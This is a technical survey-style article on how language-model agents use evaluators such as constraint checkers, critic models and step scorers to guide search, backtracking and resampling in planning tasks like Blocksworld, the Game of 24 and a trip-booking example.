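# Critic models and constraint checkers in search-based planning by language-model agents

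## Planning agents, search and the signals that judge their steps

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions and ordinary software, called the harness, carries them out. The model reads the task and a record of what has happened so far, then writes the next action. The harness executes the action, adds the result to the record and passes the record back to the model. This loop runs until the task is complete or the agent reaches a limit on time or steps. Many actions are tool calls, which are requests to outside software such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. The result of a tool call is an observation. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of agents on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a task as a desired end state plus a completion criterion that someone can check. The task's horizon is the number of decisions or actions needed to reach that end state.

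Planning means working out a sequence of actions before carrying them out. A state describes everything about the situation at one moment that affects what can happen next, such as which block sits on which or how much money is left. An action turns one state into another. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the starting state to the goal. It is valid if each action is possible in the state where it is taken and the final state meets the goal. A partial plan is the beginning of such a sequence, with the later actions not yet chosen.

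The planner is the language model that proposes steps or whole plans. The simplest agents always take its first suggestion. An agent that searches gets several suggestions from the planner, pursues the promising ones and can return to an earlier point when a course of action fails. The evaluator identifies which suggestions are promising. The term covers anything that judges a step or a plan during the search.

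### Two running examples

Blocksworld is a toy problem in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down, unstack it from another block or stack it on another block. Each action has preconditions, facts that must be true before the action can happen. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) tell language models that the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of the block.

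Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The goal is to build a tower with A on B and B on C in at most six actions. One plan achieves this: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B.

Researchers write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, describe its two parts. A domain file defines the types of objects, the relationships they can stand in (predicates) and the available actions. A task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The Blocksworld domain in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) needs only five predicates: a block is clear, is on the table, is on another block or is in the hand, and the hand is empty. Picking up a block then looks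 like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (ontable ?b) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (clear ?b)) (not (ontable ?b)) (not (handempty))))
```

An action's effect lists what becomes true and what stops being true, and everything else stays the same. A program can therefore replay any plan exactly. Before each action, it checks the preconditions and stops if any is false. Otherwise, it updates the state and continues. After the last action, it checks whether the state satisfies the goal. Programs that do this are called plan validators. Corrêa and colleagues ran one of them, VAL, on every plan their language models wrote.

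The other example is an invented agent that books trips. A user wants to be in Lisbon by 18:00 on Thursday, stay two nights and spend no more than €600 on flight and hotel together. The agent has two tools: `search` returns flights and hotels with times and prices, and `book` pays for one of them, with no refund. Suppose the search returns a €310 flight that lands at 21:15, a €340 flight that lands at 17:20 and a €390 flight that lands at 16:40. The cheapest hotel costs €240 for the two nights, so only the €340 flight meets both the deadline and the budget.

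The PDDL files contain all the facts about the blocks, but an agent planning the trip has to look up facts with the search tool as it goes, and a price may have changed by the time it pays.

### Why an early mistake can ruin a long plan

Suppose the agent begins the Blocksworld task by picking up B and stacking it on C. Both actions are legal, and they achieve half of the goal. But A, which has to end up at the top, is now at the bottom of a tower of three. Finishing from here takes eight more actions, ten in all, so the agent can no longer meet the six-action limit. Booking the €390 flight causes the same problem in the trip task. The flight lands in time and costs less than €600, but once the agent has paid for it, the user can't afford any hotel.

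Longer tasks make this worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple model in which each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and the agent never repairs an error, so $t$ steps all succeed with probability $p^t$. An agent that is right 95% of the time per step completes 20 steps without an error about 36% of the time, compared with about 82% at 99% accuracy per step. The longest task the agent can complete with success rate $s$ is roughly $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps. For a 50% success rate, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 steps at 99%.

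Real agents depart from these assumptions in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with number values and asked them only to look up words and keep a running total, which required no planning. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model of 2025, was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. The models' own earlier errors were part of the cause, since later accuracy dropped further when the experimenters planted wrong totals in the history. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 in its thinking mode carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Errors also cluster on particular steps. In *LEAD* (2026), o4-mini and GPT-5.2 had error rates near zero on most steps of a large puzzle and above 50% on a few hard ones. Majority voting over repeated attempts did not solve the hard steps, because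 the model kept making the same mistake.

Some early errors are hard to see later. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that store a wrong assumption or a faulty intermediate table and then reuse it as if it were correct, which can produce work that is consistent but wrong. If the booking agent misreads Thursday's date, the flight and hotel will match each other, but both will be booked for the wrong date.

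A test at the end of the plan would catch most of this, but late, and often after the agent has spent the money. Trying every possible plan is also impractical, since five options at each of six steps already make 15,625 sequences. An agent that looks ahead has to decide which unfinished plans deserve more work, so it must judge plans before their outcomes are known.

### Four kinds of evaluator

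A constraint checker is a program that tests a step or plan against stated rules and always gives the same result for the same input. It uses an exact copy of the rules and the state, while the planner relies on text that it can misinterpret.

A test on a tool's output checks what a tool call returned, for instance whether the flights are for the right date or whether code passes its unit tests. It uses a fact from outside the model that did not exist when the planner wrote the step.

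A step scorer, also known as a process reward model, is a model trained to give intermediate steps a numerical score. It learns from many steps labeled for quality, often from the same kind of task it will score.

A critic call is a separate request for a language model with no special training to judge or criticise a step or plan. The call may add only a narrower question to what the planner already has, unless the developer supplies new documents or tool results, or uses a different model.

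The choice between a critic model and a constraint checker depends largely on whether anyone can write the requirement down. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) separate hard constraints, such as correct timing and resource use, from soft ones, such as style and the user's preferences. In their LLM-Modulo design, where outside critics vet the plans a language model drafts, programs judge the hard constraints, and language models may help with the soft ones. For example, a program can check a trip against the user's budget, but a critic model may be the only way to judge whether the hotel is in a pleasant part of town.

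In their survey of search methods for language models, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that search is most effective where the final result can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming. Experimenters often use an oracle, an evaluator that is always right because it has the answer key. An oracle shows the best result a search could reach, but one is almost never available outside experiments.

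### From exact planners to self-scoring models

STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971, searched over exact descriptions of states and actions, and Drew McDermott and colleagues created PDDL in 1998 so that such classical planners could compete on the same problems. These programs could determine which steps were legal, but they had to estimate which legal step led towards the goal, using heuristics that were written by hand or learned from data. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, May 2023) used a language model to make that estimate. It tested the method on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 proposed next steps and rated each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program kept the best five. This solved 74% of 100 games, against 4% when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning in one pass;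 about 60% of the one-pass attempts could no longer succeed after the first step. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, May 2023) introduced RAP, in which one model proposes actions and also predicts the state that follows. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, October 2023) introduced LATS, in which the model also scored its own steps, but only after the environment had returned an observation, so the score could take account of what the action had done.

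RAP's Blocksworld score combined the probability that the model itself gave to an action with a hand-written count of how many goal conditions the new state met. Such a count can mislead. In the three-block task, the bad opening, which puts B on C, meets one of the two conditions, while the good opening, which moves C to the table, meets neither. Hao and colleagues report a similar case in which reaching one goal first blocked the other, and RAP recovered only because its search went back and tried other paths.

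Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan by themselves, citing tests in which only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. Newer models have made that claim outdated. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, while the best classical planner they tested solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when all the meaningful names were replaced with random strings. An evaluator that greatly improved GPT-4's plans in 2023 may therefore add much less to a 2026 planner. Evaluators are still useful, because Gemini failed to solve 115 of the 360 tasks and a validator was needed to identify which ones.

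### Counting an evaluator's errors

Measuring an evaluator requires steps whose true quality is known. A finished plan is good if it is valid, and a partial plan is good if it can be completed into a valid plan within whatever limits apply. Blocksworld needs its six-action limit because the hand can undo any move, so without a limit every legal opening would count as good.

Suppose a planner proposes 100 steps, of which 40 are good, and an evaluator sorts them as follows.

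| | Good steps | Bad steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Evaluator rejects | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad steps that the evaluator accepts, here 12 of 60, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of good steps that it rejects, 4 of 40, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted steps that are good, 36 of 48, or 75%. Without the evaluator, 40% of the steps were good, so filtering has added 35 percentage points. This difference between precision and the planner's own success rate is called the verifier gain, and it is the most that filtering can add.

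Precision depends on the planner as well as the evaluator. If only 10 of the 100 steps had been good, an evaluator with the same two error rates would accept 9 good steps and 18 bad ones, and its precision would drop to 33%.

A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid plan, and complete if it never rejects a valid plan or the beginning of one. A checker for the trip that requires arrival by 18:00 and limits spending so far to €600 is complete, and it is sound for finished trips under those rules. Yet it accepts the €390 flight as a first step, because the total exceeds the budget only when the agent adds a hotel. A better version adds the price of the cheapest hotel before comparing the total with the budget. A careless version might require the flight to cost no more than half the budget, and it would reject the €340 flight, the only one that works. Soundness also covers only the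 rules the checker applies. If they leave out a city tax at the hotel, a trip can pass and still cost more than €600.

A whole planning system is also called sound if it returns only valid plans, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a sound checker is enough to make a language-model system's output sound. Completeness depends on the planner eventually proposing the right candidate. If it never suggests the €340 flight, the checker can only keep rejecting the others.

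## Where the evaluator acts: ranking, pruning, revising and backtracking

The same wrong verdict can waste a few model calls or lose the only workable plan, depending on how the search uses it. Some searches run the evaluator only on finished plans. Others run it at every step and discard the partial plans it rejects, along with every plan that could have been built from them. Many evaluators give scores instead of a yes or no. For these, a false acceptance is a bad candidate that scores high enough to stay in the search, and a false rejection is a good candidate that scores too low to stay.

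### Ranking finished plans

In best-of-N selection, the planner writes N complete plans independently, the evaluator scores each one, and the program returns the plan with the highest score. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being good, eight attempts have an 83% chance of including at least one good plan, but the program returns a good plan only if the evaluator scores it above the bad ones.

When the evaluator ranks a batch of plans, a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection. A single bad plan with the top score becomes the answer, and a larger batch contains more bad plans that might get that score. A false rejection does little harm as long as another good plan remains in the batch.

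Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, write eight solutions to each problem in 23 sets. On average, at least one of the eight was correct for 79.8% of problems, but choosing the solution whose last step got the highest score from a step scorer gave a correct answer for only 72.7%. A majority vote among the eight answers, which needs no evaluator, reached 71.4%. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found that agents that search, write code and use tools also often failed to choose the successful attempt, even though more attempts raised the share of tasks with at least one success.

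### Revising one plan

An agent can also keep a single plan and revise it. The evaluator returns a verdict, usually with some criticism, and the planner rewrites the plan until it passes or the rounds run out. The loop ends with a bad plan if the evaluator wrongly accepts one, and when the evaluator wrongly rejects a good plan, the planner may break it while revising. The program can limit that damage by saving every version and returning the one with the best score.

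In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a program acted much like an evaluator that rejects everything. Whenever an agent tried to finish, the program prompted it to keep working until it had used a set budget of text. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and for some agents it fell from the start. On individual tasks, agents that had been right with a small budget were often wrong with a larger one. Each budget was tested in a fresh run, so chance explains some of these reversals, but the researchers also attribute them to the growing history interfering with reasoning that had been correct.

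*CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared revision with other methods on five kinds of task, including Blocksworld and the Game of 24. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the planner, up to four rounds of criticism and revision solved 65.1% of problems on average. Voting over eight independent attempts solved 64.4%, and a Tree of Thoughts search solved 72.5%.

### Beam search over partial plans

Beam search grows several partial plans side by side. At each step the planner proposes K extended plans in total, the evaluator scores them, and the program keeps only the best b. The planner then proposes K/b extensions of each remaining plan. The Game of 24 search in *Tree of Thoughts* worked this way.

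A false rejection is final in this design, since the search never returns to a deleted branch. A false acceptance takes one of the b places. One such error may do no harm, but if bad candidates fill all the places, the search loses the good ones. In the three-block task, a beam of width one that ranked states by goal conditions met after two actions would keep the state with B on C and lose the six-action plan.

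Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with sampling the same number of complete solutions, using the 7-billion-parameter models Mistral and DeepSeekMath. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, search with a step scorer was more than 20 percentage points ahead when each method produced one solution. With 32 solutions it was about 5 points behind, and nearly 30 points behind on the harder MATH problems. The comparison counts a problem as solved if any of the solutions is correct, which favours plain sampling, because a real agent would still have to choose one. The researchers found clearer evidence of why searches failed by continuing each partial solution several times to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches guided by a model that estimates the chance of success,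 the planner had produced a workable path at some step, but the evaluator had ranked it too low to keep.

*PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Game of 24. Starting from 4, 7, 8 and 8, the planner generates three possible first steps, and the evaluator scores the positions they lead to.

| First step | Numbers left | Average score | Can it reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
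| 4 + 8 = 12 | 7, 8, 12 | 82 | No |
| 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 7, 8, 2 | 80 | No |
| 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 4, 7, 1 | 76 | Yes: 7 − 1 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24 |

A program that keeps only the two highest-scored positions will delete the only one that works if the evaluator ranks it third or lower. Averaging repeated scores may not help. Qian and colleagues had a language model, Ministral-3-14B, score candidates for the next city on the shortest tour of 50 cities. At points where the right next city was not the nearest one, its average rank was 5.11, both after one round of scoring and after averaging 16 rounds. Keeping the top four candidates would have deleted the right city 64.4% of the time.

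### Best-first search and the first web agents

Best-first search keeps every unexplored state in a queue ordered by score and always continues from the highest-scoring one. A false rejection moves a good state down the queue, which delays the search but loses the state only if the budget runs out before the search reaches it. A false acceptance makes the search explore a dead end for a while. It does more harm when the score also determines when to stop, because the agent then commits to a bad result.

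In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) used best-first search on realistic copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. Their evaluator was a GPT-4o critic prompted with the task, screenshots of the pages visited so far, the earlier actions and the current web address. The model judged whether the current state was a success (1 point), a failure on the way to success (0.5) or a plain failure (0), and the program averaged 20 of these scores.

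The search took the top state from the queue and scored it. If the score reached a stopping threshold, or the search had already examined 20 states, the agent went to the best state found. Otherwise the planner proposed five actions, and the program tried each one and added the resulting pages to the queue. Paths could be at most five actions deep. A new page entered the queue with the score of the page before it and got its own score only when its turn came, which greatly reduced switching between pages. To return to an earlier page, the program reset the whole website and replayed the actions that had led there, because the browser's back button could lose the scroll position or text already typed into a form.

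With GPT-4o as the planner, search raised success from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena, and from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, which also require the agent to understand images. On 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks, Koh and colleagues changed only the evaluator:

| Evaluator | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgment | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B, average of 20 | 30.0% |
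| GPT-4o, average of 5 | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 | 37.0% |
| Oracle | 43.5% |

Averaging helped much more here than in the test with 50 cities. It removes random variation between judgments, but not errors that the model makes every time. Ranking complete attempts with the same GPT-4o evaluator levelled off at about 30%, so using the scores during the search worked better on these tasks.

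Later work has complicated that result. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) reached 54.6% on WebArena, also with GPT-4o and best-first search, but much of the improvement came from changes other than search. On a subset of 155 tasks, a simple agent without search solved 47.7%. Filtering out impossible actions, merging duplicates and varying the prompt raised this to 54.8%. Adding a basic tree search lowered it to 51.6%, and better rules for choosing actions and returning to earlier pages then raised it to 60.0%. The drop was only five tasks and may be chance, but it gives no evidence that search helps by itself.

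Best-first search scored lowest in the mathematics tests by Cinquin and colleagues, with 46.0% correct compared with 72.7% for best-of-eight. Their version stopped at the first complete solution, so it had no other solution to compare if that one was wrong.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search also keeps alternative branches available, but it deliberately revisits states it has rarely tried. In each round, the program moves down the tree from the start, picking one child at each level, until it reaches a state it has not yet expanded. The planner proposes next steps from there, and the program follows one of them, often to the end of a plan, and scores the outcome. It then updates the average score of every state along the path.

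The choice at each level goes to the child with the highest value of this formula, which Zhou and colleagues use in LATS:

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s) = V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

Here $V(s)$ is the average score of outcomes reached through state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to it, and $N(p)$ is the number of visits to its parent $p$. The second term is a bonus for states with few visits, weighted by the constant $w$.

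Suppose the search has visited a parent 10 times. Child A has an average of 0.6 over 8 visits, and child B has 0.4 over 2 visits. With $w = 1$, A gets 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14 and B gets 0.4 + 1.07 = 1.47, so the search tries B again despite its lower average. If that visit scores 1, B's average rises to 0.6. If it scores 0, the average falls to 0.27, and after a second 0 the search returns to A. With $w = 0.2$, the search would have chosen A instead of B.

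A false rejection therefore only delays the search, provided that later visits give better scores. If the evaluator repeats the mistake, the exploration bonus only leads to more visits with wrong scores. A false acceptance raises the average score of every state above it, so the search visits that part of the tree more often until lower scores bring the averages down.

Scoring only finished outcomes avoids some of the evaluator's least accurate ratings. Cinquin and colleagues found that their step scorer's ratings correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Monte Carlo search, which used only the final ratings, ranked best on average among their tree searches. It still didn't beat best-of-eight, and it generated far more text.

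On a live website, an agent has to click through a branch to follow it to the end. Wei and colleagues list 20 to 50 such trials per task as typical for agents. *Plan-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of branches by searching over short instructions, such as "filter results by price", instead of single clicks. After the agent carries out an instruction, the evaluator gives 1 or 0 for whether it worked and a score between 0 and 1 for progress on the whole task, and the program multiplies the two. A wrong 0 would erase a good branch's reward, so a failed instruction first goes to a repair step that rewrites it. With GPT-4o, Plan-MCTS solved 39.2% of WebArena tasks, compared with 37.2% for WebPilot, an earlier Monte Carlo method using the same model.

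In *TreeFlex*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) don't score individual states. They argue that a state's usefulness changes as the agent finds new evidence in other branches, which a score fixed at the time of the visit can't reflect. Their agent writes a short summary of each saved state. The same model then reads all the summaries, picks a state to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. It also approves or rejects each proposed solution. After training, a 9-billion-parameter model working this way solved 54.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 43.3% for a method that hands subtasks to side branches. The two systems differ in several ways, so the gain can't be attributed solely to the lack of state scores.

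### Choosing where to return after a rejection

The simplest response to a dead end is to undo the latest decision and try another option. If none is left, the search goes back one more decision. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) does this for agents that operate graphical interfaces, returning to the nearest earlier screen that still has untried actions.

Backtracking one decision at a time can waste a lot of work when the mistake came much earlier. Suppose the booking agent drafts a trip before paying for anything. It chooses the €390 flight, then a museum, then a restaurant, and finally looks for a hotel. Every hotel would push the total for flight and hotel over the €600 limit. The agent would try every other restaurant, and then every other museum, before it reconsidered the flight.

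In CORE, a method by Song and colleagues, the checker identifies the decisions that caused the failure and returns them as a conflict core, a set of decisions that no valid complete plan contains together. The search jumps back to the latest decision in that set and changes it. Changing only the decisions made after that point can't resolve the conflict, so the search can skip their alternatives without missing a valid plan. The search also stores the set and skips any later candidate that would contain the whole set, without calling the checker again. Constraint solvers have used both techniques since the 1990s.

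In the trip example, each hotel conflicts with the €390 flight. Once the checker has ruled out every hotel, it has shown that the flight alone makes the trip impossible, and the search jumps straight back to the choice of flight. This requires the complete list of hotels. If the search tool returned only the first ten, the checker can't certify the conflict, and CORE goes back one decision as usual.

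Song and colleagues illustrate the jump with a Game of 24 that starts from 1, 3, 4 and 6:

1. The planner adds 1 and 3, which leaves 4, 4 and 6.
2. It adds the original 4 to 6, which leaves 4 and 10.
3. It adds those and gets 14, which the checker rejects.

The checker then tries everything that 4, 4 and 6 can make. There are ten different second steps, each with at most six ways to finish, and none of these finishes gives 24. The conflict core therefore contains only the first decision, 1 + 3. The search skips the remaining second and third steps and changes the first one. It divides 3 by 4, subtracts the result from 1 to get ¼, and divides 6 by ¼ to get 24.

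The example is a little too convenient, because a checker that can work through every continuation could have rejected 1 + 3 immediately or solved the puzzle without a language model. The method is more useful when the checker can find the cause of a failure with little computation, such as when a Blocksworld action fails because an earlier move put a block in the way.

CORE never deletes a valid solution, and finds one whenever one exists, if six conditions hold:

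- Every stored conflict is a real one.
- The number of options at each step and the length of plans are finite.
- The planner eventually proposes every legal option at a state to which the search returns.
- The checker never rejects the beginning of a valid plan.
- The final check accepts all valid complete plans and no others.
- The search doesn't run out of budget.

The third and sixth conditions are hard to meet with a language model. In the experiments with real models, the planner sampled four options at a time and each problem had a limit of 32 checker calls, so the guarantee did not apply to those runs.

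Song and colleagues first tested the search on 2,000 puzzles, without a language model. Solving a puzzle means giving each point in a network one of three colours so that connected points have different colours. Every method received the same suggestions in the same order and solved every puzzle. The table gives the median number of checker calls.

| Points to colour | Back one decision | Jump only | Jump and store conflicts |
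|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 32 | 31 | 31 |
| 24 | 95 | 70 | 69 |
| 30 | 223.5 | 147 | 134.5 |
| 36 | 267 | 189 | 173.5 |

Most of the reduction in checker calls comes from the jump. On the five language-model tasks, CORE with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved an average of 75.9% of problems, compared with 72.5% for Tree of Thoughts, and made 10.9 checker calls per problem instead of 18.6. With Qwen3-8B, it solved 84.2% compared with 81.8%, using 12.0 calls instead of 19.0. Without the jump, CORE's success rate with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell to 72.9%, about the same as Tree of Thoughts. Both models are small, and the researchers did not measure running time, which also includes finding and certifying conflicts.

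### Pruning or lowering a score

A hard rejection prunes the candidate. A soft rejection lowers its score, so the search tries other candidates first but can still come back to it. A wrong soft rejection delays the search, which a larger budget can make up for, but a wrongly pruned candidate is lost whatever the budget, unless the planner happens to propose the same step again.

Hard rejection suits a checker that is complete for the rule it applies. If the hand is already holding a block, it can't pick up another, and no later action will make that step legal. A critic's judgment that a step is "unpromising" doesn't guarantee that the step should be rejected. Small error rates also compound over several steps. If only one six-step plan works and the evaluator wrongly prunes 10% of good steps, that plan survives about 53% of the time.

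Qian and colleagues work out how large a difference in scores would justify pruning. Suppose an evaluator's average score for any candidate can be wrong by up to $L$ points, no matter how many times the program asks. Two candidates' scores can then be wrong in opposite directions, so an observed gap of up to $2L$ may be entirely due to error. The true gap has to exceed $4L$ to guarantee an observed gap larger than $2L$. In the example with 4, 7, 8 and 8, the position that worked was 6 points behind the leader. If scores can be off by 5 points, only a gap of more than 10 would justify deleting it.

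Since $L$ is usually unknown, the method uses practice tasks to set the threshold. It runs the search on them without the new rule, then uses a reliable check to find which candidates could have led to a solution. For each task, it records the largest gap between the leader and the best workable candidate. The threshold is a gap that would have kept a workable candidate at every step in about 95% of those tasks. Across three kinds of task and five search programs, the rule cut model requests by 6% to 9%. Performance rose by about one point with a budget of 100 requests, but with 300 or 500 the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The threshold has to be set again whenever the evaluator, the search program or the type of task changes.

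CORE makes the same distinction. Its checker returns "pass", "fail" with a certified conflict, or "unknown", and an "unknown" step stays in the plan for now. Conflicts that a language model suspects may guide the search but never enter the permanent store. In a test that relied on suspected conflicts, using them only to guide the search, the success rate was 74.9%, one point below the full method, and the search needed 14.3 checker calls instead of 10.9.

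A soft rejection can turn into a hard one if the queue is too short to hold the rejected candidates. Dihan and colleagues keep only four untried actions in their queue and drop the lowest-scoring ones when it overflows.

### When the agent can't go back

All these ways of backtracking work only if the agent can return to an earlier state. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is easy for many language tasks, because the program only has to restore the earlier text. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what the agent has read and concluded, which the program can always roll back, from what it has changed in the outside world. Reading a file changes nothing, some changes can be undone exactly, and others can't practically be undone. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists examples of actions that search methods can't take back, including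 sending an email, making a financial trade and giving a patient medication.

Resetting and replaying, as Koh and colleagues did, works on a test copy of a shop, but a real shop can't be reset, and replaying a purchase there could buy the item twice. Best-of-N has the same problem if the agent has to carry out each plan before the evaluator can rank it. Backtracking is easier in software work because TreeFlex can save a snapshot of the code at every state and restore it later.

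Dihan and colleagues built their web agent around this limit. Before an action, simple rules flag anything that might change stored data, such as pressing a button that isn't obviously for searching or navigation. The search tries safe actions before flagged ones. After an action, the program checks the browser's network traffic for requests to change something on the server. If the action did change something, the program discards all earlier states and makes the current page the new start of the search. If nothing has changed, the program can return to an earlier page by replaying the steps in a separate tab, but it gives up if any page looks different from before.

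Only about 37% of the flagged actions changed anything, so the first check flags more actions than necessary, which adds some delay. A missed action is worse, because the network check detects the change only after it has happened.

An agent can also predict what an action would do instead of taking it. In *WebWorld* (2026), a model trained to predict web pages let an agent compare three possible actions before each step. The score on a set of simple web tasks rose only from 64.3 to 64.8, and it fell to 63.8 when GPT-4o made the predictions. Prediction avoids side effects, but the evaluator then judges a page that may not match the real one.

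The trip agent should finish searching before it first calls `book`. It can compare every flight with every hotel without spending any money, and it should check both prices again just before it pays. Once it has bought the €340 flight, any further search must work within the remaining €260, so it can't book a hotel that now costs €270. The evaluator that approves a payment should be stricter than the one that guides the search, because the agent can reconsider a trip it wrongly rejected but can't undo a wrong payment.

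## How accurate an evaluator must be before search helps

For finished plans, three rates determine how much an evaluator helps: the planner's success rate $p$, the evaluator's false acceptance rate $f$, and its true acceptance rate $t$ (one minus the false rejection rate).

### Precision and verifier gain

Of everything the planner writes, the evaluator accepts a share $pt$ that is good and a share $(1-p)f$ that is bad. This gives the precision:

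$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a planner produces a good plan 30% of the time and the evaluator accepts 90% of good plans. Out of 1,000 plans, 300 are good, and the evaluator accepts 270 of them. The table shows what happens to the 700 bad ones.

| False acceptance rate | Good plans that pass | Bad plans that pass | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 270 | 35 | 89% | 59 points |
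| 20% | 270 | 140 | 66% | 36 points |
| 84% | 270 | 588 | 31% | 1 point |

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the verifier gain, here precision minus $p$, to predict how much resampling with an evaluator would help. All three evaluators recognise good plans equally well, but the third accepts nearly every plan, so its approval is very weak evidence that a plan is good.

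The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The planner's odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, and filtering multiplies them by $t/f$. An evaluator that accepts good and bad plans at the same rate ($t = f$) adds nothing, and one that accepts bad plans more often than good ones makes the result worse. Halving $f$ doubles the odds, while raising $t$ from 90% to 100% improves them by only 11%. As long as the planner can try again, it is usually better to reduce false acceptances first.

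The accuracy an evaluator needs also depends on how often the planner succeeds. For 95% of accepted plans to be good, an evaluator that accepts 90% of good plans ($t$ = 90%) can accept at most 19% of bad plans if the planner succeeds 80% of the time, 2% if it succeeds 30% of the time, and about 0.25% if it succeeds 5% of the time. Weak planners therefore need a much stricter evaluator, although they also have the most to gain from one.

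### Why resampling stops helping

Suppose a program asks for one plan after another and returns the first that the evaluator accepts. Each attempt has a probability $s = pt + (1-p)f$ of passing. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance that the program returns a good plan within $N$ attempts:

$$S_N = \frac{pt}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one plan passes, and the fraction in front is the precision. More attempts bring the bracketed part closer to 1 but don't change the precision. If 66% of the plans that pass are good, the first plan to pass has a 66% chance of being good, whether it was the second attempt or the two-hundredth. The same formula holds if the program collects all $N$ plans and picks one at random from those that pass.

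For the planner above, the chance of returning a good plan is as follows.

| False acceptance rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 89% |
| 20% | 27% | 52% | 66% | 66% |
| 84% | 27% | 31% | 31% | 31% |

With a single attempt, adding any of the three evaluators lowers the success rate below the 30% the planner achieves alone, because they reject one good plan in ten and there is no second plan to fall back on. Iyengar found the same effect in agents that fix software bugs. With one attempt per bug, requiring approval from a language-model evaluator lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy was to use no evaluator with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

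Lu and colleagues compared the limit with results from actual resampling. They tested each of 12 models as a planner with each of the same 12 as its evaluator, and let the planner try each problem up to ten times. The measured improvement followed the predicted gain, more closely at ten attempts than at three, although the size of the improvement varied with how similar the two models were.

### Why false acceptances collect on hard tasks

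So far we have assumed that $p$ is the same for every task, which is rarely true. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. They actually do so 61% of the time, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. When the model can't solve a problem, any answer the evaluator accepts is wrong.

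Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how an imperfect evaluator limits resampling on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. The evaluator was each task's original unit tests, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the original tests but fail the larger set. Even with unlimited resampling, some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

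They then added a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed lost a fixed number of points, and a task with no passing program scored 0. No points were deducted for making an attempt. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

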